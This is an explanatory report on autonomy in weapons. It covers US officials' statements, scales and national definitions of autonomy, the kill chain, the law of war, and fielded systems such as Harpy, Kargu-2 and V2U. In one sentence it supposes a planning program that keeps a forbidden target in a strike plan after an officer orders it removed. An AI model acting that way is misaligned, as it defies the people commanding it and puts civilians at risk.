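# Whether weapons should be kept simple and do only what they are told

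## The principle and the terms it depends on

Armed forces have long handed parts of an attack to machines. The American Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo first used in combat in May 1943, detected German submarines with hydrophones and steered itself at them. Since the 1980s, the Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on warships have had modes in which they fire at incoming missiles and aircraft on their own, while an operator watches and can step in. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces this history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Governments have been discussing at the United Nations since 2014 how much more to hand over.

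Some officers, officials and researchers hold that a weapon should have no more intelligence than its task needs and should act only on a human commander's orders. This report calls that cautious view the principle. Intelligence here means the range of situations that a weapon's software can interpret and respond to suitably. Autonomy means how much the weapon does without further human input once someone has activated it, especially in choosing and attacking targets. People tend to conflate the two in ordinary speech, but much of the argument about the principle depends on distinguishing them.

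### What Selva and Work said

Two Americans gave the principle its best-known wording, but what they said is narrower than the versions that circulate. One of them, General Paul Selva, spoke at a Georgetown University event in April 2017, when he was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the US military. He said that narrow AI means teaching a machine one specific task, and he likened general AI to the robot assassin in the film *Terminator 2*, a "self-aware machine that thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong". The statement that the military has no interest in general AI is a paraphrase by Mark Pomerleau, who covered the event for the defence news site C4ISRNET.

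Selva's own worry that day was about narrow AI. Using himself as the example, he said somebody could write algorithms that target every grey-haired man with a flat-top haircut and build them into a weapon that kills without anyone's approval. "I don't think we need to go there," he said. He did want narrow AI that sorts information for commanders, and wanted it quickly, because he thought slow weapons on a fast battlefield would "get our clock cleaned".

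Selva went further before the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017. He said it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life, because American forces "take our values to war" and the law of war demands proportional and discriminate action. A year earlier, he had called this "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross" (Scharre, 2017, *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*). But he thought the United States should still study such weapons to find and exploit their weaknesses. He also found the case for AI in command and control "very compelling", especially where machines deal with other machines in space and cyberspace. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition until shortly before the hearing, had considered the same facts about speed and was more pessimistic. *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide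 Who Dies* (Breaking Defense, 2017) reports that he doubted the United States could insist on a human decision against an enemy who had dropped the requirement.

In the Senate exchange, Selva defended a rule that the Pentagon had never adopted. Senator Peters had just told him that Pentagon policy forbids any machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the decision, and Selva replied that he was "an advocate for keeping that restriction". Work, who was deputy secretary at the time, later wrote that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack or be able to stop one, and that it sets up a process through which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

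Work's position is harder to pin down, partly because it changed. In 2016, while still in office, he said that "we will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision". The NZ Herald reported both the remark and his exception for things that happen faster than a person can react, and iHLS's *Pentagon Concerned About Killer Robots* adds his examples, cyber and electronic warfare. *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) reported that he hinted the same year that the policy could change if a rival were more willing to delegate that authority.

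By 2018 Work had left government and set a different limit. Defense One's summary of its article *Pentagon Doesn’t Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says* is that no one at the Defense Department wants weapons that make their own decisions. Work himself rejected a weapon with general AI, which "sets its own goals and can change them". He then described an imagined missile that spots a formation of enemy tanks, works out which one is the command tank and picks the most lethal way to hit it. "It's a totally autonomous weapon and it will do what it's asked to do," he said, and he called that a good thing.

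So the two men objected to different things. Selva ruled out a machine that kills without a human decision, however narrow its AI. Work accepted such a machine as long as it kept to the goal people had given it. His 2021 paper says that a person must decide to start a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, but that the weapon may then finish the sequence "without further human oversight". Citing both men for one principle therefore combines two positions that conflict on the missile in Work's example.

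Both men used "general AI" to describe a machine with a will of its own. In the sense that matters in 2026, general-purpose AI is a model that can do many kinds of task nobody specifically built it for. The standard example is a large language model, which can summarise reports, write code and draft plans. Being able to do many tasks doesn't by itself mean that a model sets its own goals, so neither man's remarks settle whether such a model belongs in a weapon.

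### Intelligence, autonomy and obedience

The principle demands that a weapon have low intelligence, have low autonomy, and obey. These properties need not go together, though people tend to assume that a more intelligent weapon is more autonomous and that a more autonomous one is less obedient. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who worked on military robotics at CNAS, argued that people use the word "autonomy" for unrelated things, including a machine's complexity and its relationship to a human controller. A mine and a toaster are both very simple, and both run without a person once activated, but they perform different tasks. Later that year, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre told diplomats that "an autonomous weapon need not be very intelligent."

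Setting intelligence against autonomy gives a grid of four cells.

| | A person decides on each attack | No person decides on the particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | Remotely piloted drone | Pressure-fuzed landmine; Harpy |
| High intelligence | Language model that drafts a strike plan for an officer | The "general AI" weapon that Selva and Work did not want |

The landmine is the purest case of a simple weapon with high autonomy. It senses only whether something heavy enough is pressing on it. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), Brennan Deveraux, a US Army War College researcher, describes a dispute over whether mines count as autonomous. The military writer T. X. Hammes calls them "essentially autonomous" because they kill without another human making that decision, while Scharre withholds the term because a mine cannot move about and search. US policy leaves mines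 out of its definition. The disagreement is mostly about a word, since Scharre's toaster comparison also puts the human "out of the loop" for mines. Autonomy is defined here only by what happens without human input after activation, so a mine is about as autonomous as anything can be.

Mines also show that designers can make a weapon more intelligent without making it more autonomous. The CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, was anchored with a torpedo inside and monitored passing vessels with sonar. It did not respond to surface ships and released the torpedo only when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It could make distinctions that a pressure fuze cannot, but people were no more involved in its attacks than in those of a land mine on a footpath.

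The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) unveiled it in the early 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017). It searches for emissions from enemy radars and attacks them, and IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous". In 2017 Scharre listed Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers. Its intelligence is still modest, because a seeker that detects radar emissions cannot identify who is standing beside the antenna.

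*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. There is little doubt about what the Harpy can do, however, and its capabilities call into question Work's 2019 claim that an unsupervised, self-targeting weapon "doesn't exist". He may have meant a weapon that no human sends out. If he meant one that finds and attacks its own target after launch, the Harpy had been on the market for over twenty years, and his 2021 paper describes several American examples.

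A language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts a strike plan for an officer belongs in the opposite corner. It can handle a far wider range of situations than a Harpy can, but it fires no weapons. Scale AI, an American company, promotes a version of this as "agentic warfare", in which AI agents combine incoming data and offer commanders courses of action. Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where such software would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. Scale AI also describes agents that "execute" multi-step actions. Software that carried out the strike plan without an officer's approval would belong in the cell to the right.

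The remotely piloted drone fills the remaining cell. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes the drones of that period as having relatively little automation, with a person in control of any weapons use at all times. The pilot supplies almost all of the intelligence. Software that recognises vehicles, or that can finish an attack after the radio link fails, starts to move the drone out of this cell, in one direction or both.

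Obedience does not appear on the grid because it varies independently of both axes. In the plainest sense, a weapon obeys when it does what its commander ordered and nothing more. Work's missile would be autonomous and obedient. A drone whose faulty release drops a bomb before the pilot gives the command has little autonomy but has still disobeyed. Selva's flat-top weapon might be horrifying precisely because it carried out its instructions perfectly. A program that fires nothing can also disobey, for instance by leaving a forbidden target in a plan after an officer has told it to remove that target. A simple weapon, or one with a person at the trigger, therefore won't necessarily obey.

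### The steps of an attack

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on which part of the attack it performs. Militaries describe an attack as a sequence of steps called the kill chain. The number of steps varies between versions, but five are enough here.

1. Find: someone or something detects an object that might be a target.
2. Identify: a person or a program works out what the object is and whose it is.
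3. Decide: someone chooses to attack it, with a particular weapon at a particular time.
4. Strike: the weapon travels to the target and hits it.
5. Assess: someone checks what the weapon hit and whether another attack is necessary.

Machines entered this sequence piecemeal. In the late 1950s, the American air defence network SAGE used data from radars around the country to track approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences could reach them. It automated finding targets and helped somewhat with the decision, but the operators gave the order. A homing missile automates the strike, while the person who launches it chooses the target.

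The order of target selection and activation also matters. Work explains that with what US policy calls a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target or a specific group of targets and then activates the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the person activates it first and the weapon selects a target afterwards. The delay between activation and selection can be seconds or, with a mine, years, and the commander's information gets older in the meantime. Autonomy may also make strikes harder to assess. Deveraux points out that autonomous weapons deep in enemy territory could strike without anyone on their own side knowing, so a commander would need later surveillance just to learn that an attack had happened.

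The intelligence can be outside the weapon. Software at a headquarters can find and identify a target, rank it above others and recommend when to fire, and an officer can then send a simple missile. Work thought this was the greater danger. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019), he imagines a system in a Chinese command centre that classifies American movements as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. The weapons in that scenario could all be simple and do only what they are told.

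### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war sets duties for anyone who plans or carries out an attack, and three of them recur in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh an attack's expected civilian harm against its military advantage, and forbids the attack if the harm would be excessive. Precaution is the duty to take steps before and during an attack to limit civilian casualties.

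These duties bind the people who use weapons. Work writes that the law "does not allow weapons to make legal determinations", and that whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. With a minefield, the officer who orders it, not the mine, complies with distinction or violates it by choosing where to lay the mines, what kind of fuze to use and whether to put up warning signs.

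How much a weapon must recognise for that officer to act lawfully depends heavily on the target. Bode and Watts think it may be reasonable to write "armoured fighting vehicle" into a targeting program, because few civilians drive one. A bridge is harder to specify, because it becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. People are harder still, because the law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but to most sensors they look much the same as soldiers who are still fighting. Judging proportionality is more demanding again, because it requires comparing two quantities that no sensor measures.

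A weapon can need less intelligence when there is little around it that it could wrongly attack. In Work's assessment, the CAPTOR mine carried very little risk of an unlawful attack because there were no civilian objects in the deep water where it listened, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Scharre expected autonomous weapons to appear first under the sea or in the air, for the same reason. The officer's legal position would be completely different if an equally crude sensor were placed beside a village road.

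### The premises to be tested

Anyone who accepts both parts of the principle, that weapons should be simple and that they should act only on human orders, must believe at least four things about the world.

- Simple weapons are more predictable than intelligent ones. The history of LOCAAS, a small American munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers whose signatures matched a stored library, suggests a complication. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders feared unintended attacks, more so as the search grew wider or longer. That fear concerned how far and how long the weapon roamed.
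- Simple weapons are no worse for civilians. Work expects the opposite, at least for target recognition, where he thinks better software will mean fewer mistaken attacks. The landmine is an uncomfortable example for the other side.
- War does not need general-purpose AI in weapons. This could be true even if armies come to depend on such AI at headquarters, and the two claims need separate evidence.
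- Commanders can keep direct command of their weapons in combat. Kendall's point about speed counts against this, and so does jamming: a pilot who has lost the radio link can't approve anything. Scharre added a third pressure in 2015, the fear that somebody else will give up direct command first.

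## How levels of autonomy in weapons are defined

Testing those premises requires a way to tell how autonomous a weapon is, and governments have not agreed on one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, international forums have no common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Engineers, armies and diplomats each have their own, and the choice of definition affects which weapons count as autonomous. The Harpy, which finds enemy radars and dives on them, is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Under the doctrine that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2011, it would have been classed as automated, so Britain could have bought Harpies and still truthfully denied owning any autonomous weapons.

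### A scale made for undersea robots

The scale that most later writers start from had nothing to do with weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control undersea vehicles, and the arms and sensors on them, from a distance. Full autonomy was out of reach, because nobody yet had the devices or knew how to build them, so they laid out the options in between. Their table filled three pages. Other researchers boiled it down to ten lines, which go roughly like this:

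1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
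10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters far more to the decision to attack than any other. At level 5 the weapon fires only if a person approves, while at level 6 it fires unless a person stops it in time, so an operator who is distracted or has been killed has in effect approved the attack. At levels 7 to 10 the machine acts without asking, and the levels differ only in what it tells the operator. Those differences are useful for grading a robot arm that recovers objects from the seabed, and a commander would want a weapon's report before launching another, but they are not much use in deciding whether to allow the weapon.

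The short list also left out much of the original 1978 table. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The table also had separate columns for the person's actions and the computer's, with arrows showing which action had to wait for which. Later researchers applied the levels to whole teams of people and machines, and Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously they had taken the levels. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that at level 6 the computer is supposed to inform the person in plenty of time to stop it, yet the table gives the person no stop function, which is the reason an air defence battery has an operator.

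### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers mostly use a shorter, three-position scale. A person is in the loop if each attack needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person watches and can stop an attack, and out of the loop if the person can neither approve nor stop one. In the loop corresponds roughly to levels 1 to 5 of the longer scale, on the loop to level 6, and out of the loop to the levels above 6.

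People disagree, though, about when a human has to give approval. In his 2021 paper for CNAS, Work describes a weapon with a human in the loop as one that performs a step of the attack and then waits for its user before going on. The Congressional Research Service applies the same phrase to the Pentagon's whole semi-autonomous category. That category includes fire-and-forget missiles, which count under this usage because a person picked the target before launch. By Work's description, these missiles have no human in the loop during flight because they don't wait for their user after launch.

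The CBU-105 is an air-dropped American weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It steers itself to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small warheads, called skeets, over an area of up to about 1,500 by 500 feet. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to pick its own vehicle. The Pentagon counts the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous, so in the Congressional Research Service's terms there is a human in the loop, even though no human decides which vehicles the skeets destroy.

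### The Pentagon's three categories

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The definitions below come from the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision left commanders less able to exercise judgment.

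- An autonomous weapon system can, after someone has activated it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" what an operator has selected, either single targets or a specific target group.

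The directive has two categories, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and operator-supervised weapons are a subtype of the second. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even while an officer stands ready to stop it. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, which matches the terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop" more closely than it matches the directive. It also calls the autonomous category "lethal", although the directive covers non-lethal force too.

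Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ in who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as one particular formation of tanks. Selecting a model of tank is not enough, though this distinction becomes difficult to apply once a formation scatters. The weapon can do nearly everything else, including searching for possible targets, tracking and identifying them, bringing them to the operator's attention, ranking the ones the operator has selected, choosing when to fire and steering itself over the last stretch to the target.

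The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication. Work's imagined missile, which finds the command tank in a formation, would therefore be semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms if an officer had picked out the formation before launch, but autonomous if the missile had found the formation by itself.

The two main definitions overlap because a weapon is classed as autonomous by what it *can* do, but as semi-autonomous by what people *intend* it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets meets both definitions if its owners intend it to hit only targets an operator picks. The Pentagon partly resolves this elsewhere in the directive by counting a weapon with both modes as autonomous for senior approval.

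The 2012 definition also referred to "a human operator", as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported when the directive came out, while the 2023 text has only "an operator". The change doesn't open that role to software, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example along a wire or with a laser. A pressure mine would otherwise meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Work lists the CAPTOR among America's autonomous weapons, and it functions as one, but the directive would not cover it because it is a mine.

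### Wider and narrower definitions

In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a general description of a target, which the Red Cross calls a target profile. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. A target profile can be the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. It can also be a certain weight on a pressure plate, which is why the Red Cross regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

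The Red Cross definition is broader than the American one. The skeets of a CBU-105 appear to meet it, since each one strikes whatever vehicle its sensors match and the pilot cannot know in advance which vehicle that will be. The Pentagon does not class the weapon as autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles beforehand, but the Red Cross is concerned with whether that person knows the particular target.

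Britain's 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that can understand higher-level intent and direction. Such a system would perceive its surroundings and choose a course of action that achieves what its commander wants. A machine that follows preset rules in response to its sensors was only "automated". Under the doctrine, a truly autonomous aircraft would in effect be self-aware and understand a situation as well as a human does. That is close to the film robot Selva had in mind, and no armed force had anything like it. The ministry kept the definition in a new edition in 2017. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that it was out of step with those of most other governments and made it harder for Britain to take a useful part in international debate.

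Under the British test, a system needed a great deal of intelligence, as the term is used here, to count as autonomous at all. Technology could also overtake the test. In 2011 no software could take a commander's intent in plain English and propose several ways of meeting it, but a large language model now can. A procurement official should not have to settle whether the model "understands" that intent before deciding which rules apply to a drone.

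China has used a list of features. Its delegation to the UN talks first put the list forward in 2018 as a description of lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2022 used it to mark out the ones that China considers unacceptable:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
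- It learns by interacting with its environment, and its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

A highly autonomous weapon can still be acceptable to China if people can suspend it at any time and it can comply with the law of war.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features, and almost none does. The pressure mine probably comes closest, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't learn. The list is also an odd basis for deciding which weapons to restrict. Weapons that attack regardless of the target are already unlawful, and few generals would want one they could never switch off. A government can therefore oppose such weapons without giving up any that it or anyone else was likely to buy.

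The table applies the wording of each definition to five weapons. The entries are interpretations of the text, and no government or Red Cross lawyer has ruled on all of them.

| Weapon | Pentagon, 2023 | Red Cross, 2021 | Britain, 2011 | On China's unacceptable list, 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-fuzed landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous | Automated | No, it does not learn |
| Fire-and-forget missile sent at a chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Automated | No, a person chose the target |
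| CBU-105 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | No, a person chose the group |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Automated | No, an operator can stop it |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | No, it does not learn |

Nothing in the table counts as autonomous under the British definition or unacceptable under the Chinese one. A government using definitions this narrow could sincerely support a ban on autonomous weapons and still keep its entire arsenal. A broad definition, by contrast, covers air defences that have protected ships since the 1980s, so anyone who adopts one must also explain which autonomous weapons are tolerable. The Red Cross, which uses a broad definition, wants to prohibit some of the weapons it calls autonomous and restrict the rest.

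### Why the Defense Science Board rejected fixed levels

All these schemes tend to give a weapon one label. In July 2012, four months before the Pentagon issued its directive, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The report, by a task force of outside advisers, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

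The task force thought the military was making too little use of automated functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, flying between waypoints and returning to base after losing contact. It believed some military leaders were holding back because the word "autonomy" made them picture computers acting out of control.

Its main objection to levels was that a machine does several things at once, and people may keep control of some while handing over others. An imaginary armed drone on patrol might fly to its area by itself and tell the crew when it arrives, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. Its software marks a few of the vehicles below as worth a closer look (level 3), but it cannot fire until the pilot approves (level 5). If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone turns for home without asking or telling anyone (about level 10). Averaging these levels would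 be meaningless, and rating the drone by its highest level would make a cautious design sound alarming.

The Defense Science Board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. Programme managers who treated the levels as a roadmap ended up with machines that performed particular functions but coped poorly with surprises. The board wanted designers to specify instead which mental tasks belong to a person and which to the computer, since the right division varies with the phase of the mission and the person's rank. The operator of one drone, the leader of a team of drones and the mission commander make different decisions, and a computer might help with any of those decisions.

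Designers would also have to state the trade-offs they were making. For example, software tuned to situations its designers understand gives more precise results in those situations but is more brittle in others. The board blamed unexamined trade-offs for higher staffing costs, avoidable collateral damage and failures that investigators later put down to "human error".

A year earlier, Johnson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from research on robots, and they doubted that the levels were in the right order. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few. If the person cannot otherwise find out what the options were, the computer has already made much of the decision, even though its role looks modest. For example, an officer who picks one target from a list of three may never learn that the computer left out forty others.

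They also distinguished a machine's ability to work without help from its freedom from outside direction. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room unaided, while NASA's engineers kept a Mars rover under tight control. They argued that autonomy is "a relationship between the machine and a task in a given situation". Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A homing missile, for example, is fully autonomous at following an aircraft.

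This criticism only partly applies to the Pentagon's categories, because they sort weapons by a single function, the selection of targets, and allow one weapon to have several modes. The board was also advising machine designers, who need far more detail than a rule can include. Its point about changes during a mission is harder for rule-writers to dismiss, because a drone can be under a pilot's close control at take-off and, if its software allows, be choosing its own targets an hour later.

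### Altius, Kargu-2 and V2U

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones and links them through its Lattice software. According to Just Security, the drones can recognise and track targets, coordinate attacks as a swarm and carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has advertised the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises it. But its chief executive reportedly told an interviewer in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. If that description holds for every customer, the Altius is semi-autonomous in use, although it can operate autonomously and has been advertised as operator-supervised.

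Just Security attributes this restraint to both the system's design and operating procedure, and it matters a lot which of them the restraint depends on more. If the software cannot launch an attack without a signal from the operator, someone would have to rewrite it to remove the human decision, whereas a single order would be enough to remove an approval step that exists only in a manual.

The dispute over the Kargu-2 is about what happened. STM, a Turkish company, makes this small attack drone, and a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya's second civil war. The drones needed no data link with an operator, so some analysts called them fully autonomous. STM disputes that, saying a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

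A weapon can lose its data link and still be semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition if an operator has already selected its target or target group. This was true of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, which could keep pursuing a selected target if the link failed. It was also true of the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal. Classifying the Kargu-2's attacks would require knowing whether anyone had selected the convoy before the drone was operating on its own. The UN report describes how the weapons were programmed, which is weaker evidence than a record of a particular strike.

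Reports point more firmly to autonomy in the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous weapon, and its onboard AI can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets even where jamming makes radio control impossible. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its intelligence service has had reason to examine the weapon closely. Investigators can learn a good deal from a captured drone about what its software can do. It is harder to learn from wreckage whether the crew had assigned it a particular vehicle, a stretch of road or anything that looked military.

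If the reports are right, the V2U finds and attacks targets by itself on the battlefield, which makes it an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions. The British and Chinese definitions are more demanding. The British doctrine of 2011 would still class it as automated, because recognising a truck does not require understanding a commander's intent. China would not class it as unacceptable unless it also learns in the field and meets the other conditions.

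### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

All three drones raise the question of whether a weapon should be called autonomous because of what it can do or because of how people use it. Just Security gives weight to both but insists that use matters, arguing that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through "the choice to let it do so".

The case for classifying a weapon by how it is used begins with the law, which holds people responsible for what they do in a particular attack. When a Patriot crew approves every launch, the battery is not operating as an autonomous weapon. A label based on the hardware would not show this, and it is the fact a commander most needs to know. The crew can also switch modes as the situation changes. Work notes that being able to return quickly to human control is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

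Even the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how they are used. It includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, if they are used with tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. If a crew fires the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, it may well lock on to a ship that nobody chose. A definition based strictly on capability also risks including too many weapons. Many drones already carry a camera and a processor, and a software update could enable some of them to choose targets. If every such drone counted as autonomous, a commander would learn very little from the label.

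How a weapon is used is hard to see from outside, however. The argument about the Kargu-2 has gone on since 2021 because it depends on what operators did and which settings they chose, and the people who know have an interest in the answer. Use can also change predictably within minutes, when the enemy jams the link or a raid is too large for the crew to handle one missile at a time. A foreign buyer may ignore the original owner's procedures. Testers have to examine all of a weapon's modes, since a tired operator can select the wrong one.

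Each test suits a different decision. Officials deciding whether to develop, buy or export a weapon should go by what it can do, because they cannot know who will be using it in ten years or under what pressure. Someone judging a particular strike should go by what the weapon did and what its operator decided. The Pentagon's directive comes fairly close to this, since it treats a weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous at the approval stage and then requires commanders to keep to the uses that senior officials approved.

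A commander who relies on procedure to keep a person in charge of an Altius has to trust everyone who could change the procedure. A wire-guided missile that an operator steers all the way to the target avoids this particular problem because it cannot choose a target. This is a real advantage of a simple weapon, but it comes from lacking one ability, which is starting an attack on something no person selected. An engineer could leave that ability out and still make the missile much better at recognising an ambulance.

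## What it means for a weapon to do only what it is told

An order to a weapon is a specification that includes both what a person enters before launch, such as coordinates or a time limit, and what engineers have already fixed in the fuze, seeker and software. The weapon acts on all of it, including parts its commander has forgotten or never knew about. A bomb flying to a grid reference and a drone sent to clear a valley of tanks may both do only what they are told, but the person who ordered the bomb decided much more about what would be hit.

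### Four kinds of order

| The order names | What a person has decided | What the machine works out | Intelligence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinate | The place and the moment | How to get there | Almost none |
| One designated object | Exactly which object to hit | How to follow the object and hit it | Little: enough to keep the object apart from its background |
| A class of objects, within an area and a time window | What kind of thing to attack, where, and until when | Which objects to attack, if any | Very little in an empty place, a great deal in a crowded one |
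| A goal | The result | The targets, the method, and when the job is done | Enough to understand the situation and the purpose |

A coordinate is the narrowest order a weapon can be given. American forces have used GPS-guided bombs and missiles since the 1991 Gulf War, according to Work's paper for CNAS. Such a bomb cannot choose a target and steers to its coordinate regardless of what is there. If a command post moved out of a building yesterday and a family moved in, the bomb has still worked as instructed, and the mistake belongs to whoever chose the coordinate.

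If the order names an object, the weapon can follow that object when it moves. The AIM-9 Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile first used in combat in 1958, homes in on the heat of an aircraft a pilot has picked out. The pilot wants to hit that aircraft, but the missile tracks a source of heat, which is why pilots under attack release flares. Most orders to weapons have a similar gap between what the person means and what the sensor can measure.

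An American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which was in service from the early 1980s but never used in combat, shows how an order can become broader after launch. A crew would fire it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile detected nothing there, it would begin a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. The order was then, in effect, to hit a ship somewhere in that area. That is easy enough on an otherwise empty ocean, but in a shipping lane the missile would need to tell a destroyer from a freighter.

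Weapons that can act on orders stating only a goal are still mostly at the planning stage. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a drone that would receive a goal and then plan its own route, find its own target and choose how to strike. Bondar and Mande wrote that nobody had fielded a drone that did all of this and that Russia's V2U came closest. Even the V2U's orders probably specify something more like a class of objects, since recognising and attacking a truck is much simpler than working out how to cut a supply line.

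Some weapons fall between these kinds, such as the CBU-105, whose 40 skeets pick which vehicles to strike within a chosen group. Work uses this weapon to argue against requiring human approval at every step. The skeets strike within seconds of release, so approving each strike would take 40 operators. He thinks such a rule could push commanders back to unguided bombs, which do more damage to their surroundings.

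Under the principle, a weapon should be both simple and obedient, and the table shows where these two requirements are in tension. The broader the order, the more interpretation it takes to obey it well. A simple weapon can still follow a very broad order. A landmine, for example, reliably follows what is roughly an order to attack anything heavy in one place, forever. It needs no interpretation because its designers settled every question crudely in advance. A simple weapon will therefore do what its commander wants only if the order is narrow or there is little else to hit where the weapon is used. A narrow order also requires current information about where the target is.

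### The scattered tank formation

Just Security describes a case in which a fairly precise order becomes vague while it is being carried out. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover, and it is unclear whether the order allows the drones to hunt for them one by one.

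Under US policy, the answer depends on whether the scattered tanks still count as the "specific target group" that an officer selected. If they don't, the swarm is choosing its own targets, and the stricter rules for autonomous weapons apply.

A lawyer could argue that the group is the tanks themselves, wherever they have gone. Another could reply that the officer approved an attack on a formation, which no longer exists. The Department of Defense directive seems to support the first argument, because its glossary mentions formations only as examples of a group.

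But winning that argument may not help the swarm. Suppose there were ten tanks, and the drones' software can recognise the model but cannot tell one tank from another. A drone that finds a tank under some trees cannot determine whether it is one of the ten. If the drone attacked anyway, it would be attacking a model of tank within an area, which the directive does not count as a specific target group. Just Security finds it unclear how narrowly the Pentagon defines a group, but the glossary at least excludes general classes. On this reading, the swarm may pursue the scattered tanks only if something has kept track of them. A reconnaissance drone that followed each tank from overhead would probably be enough.

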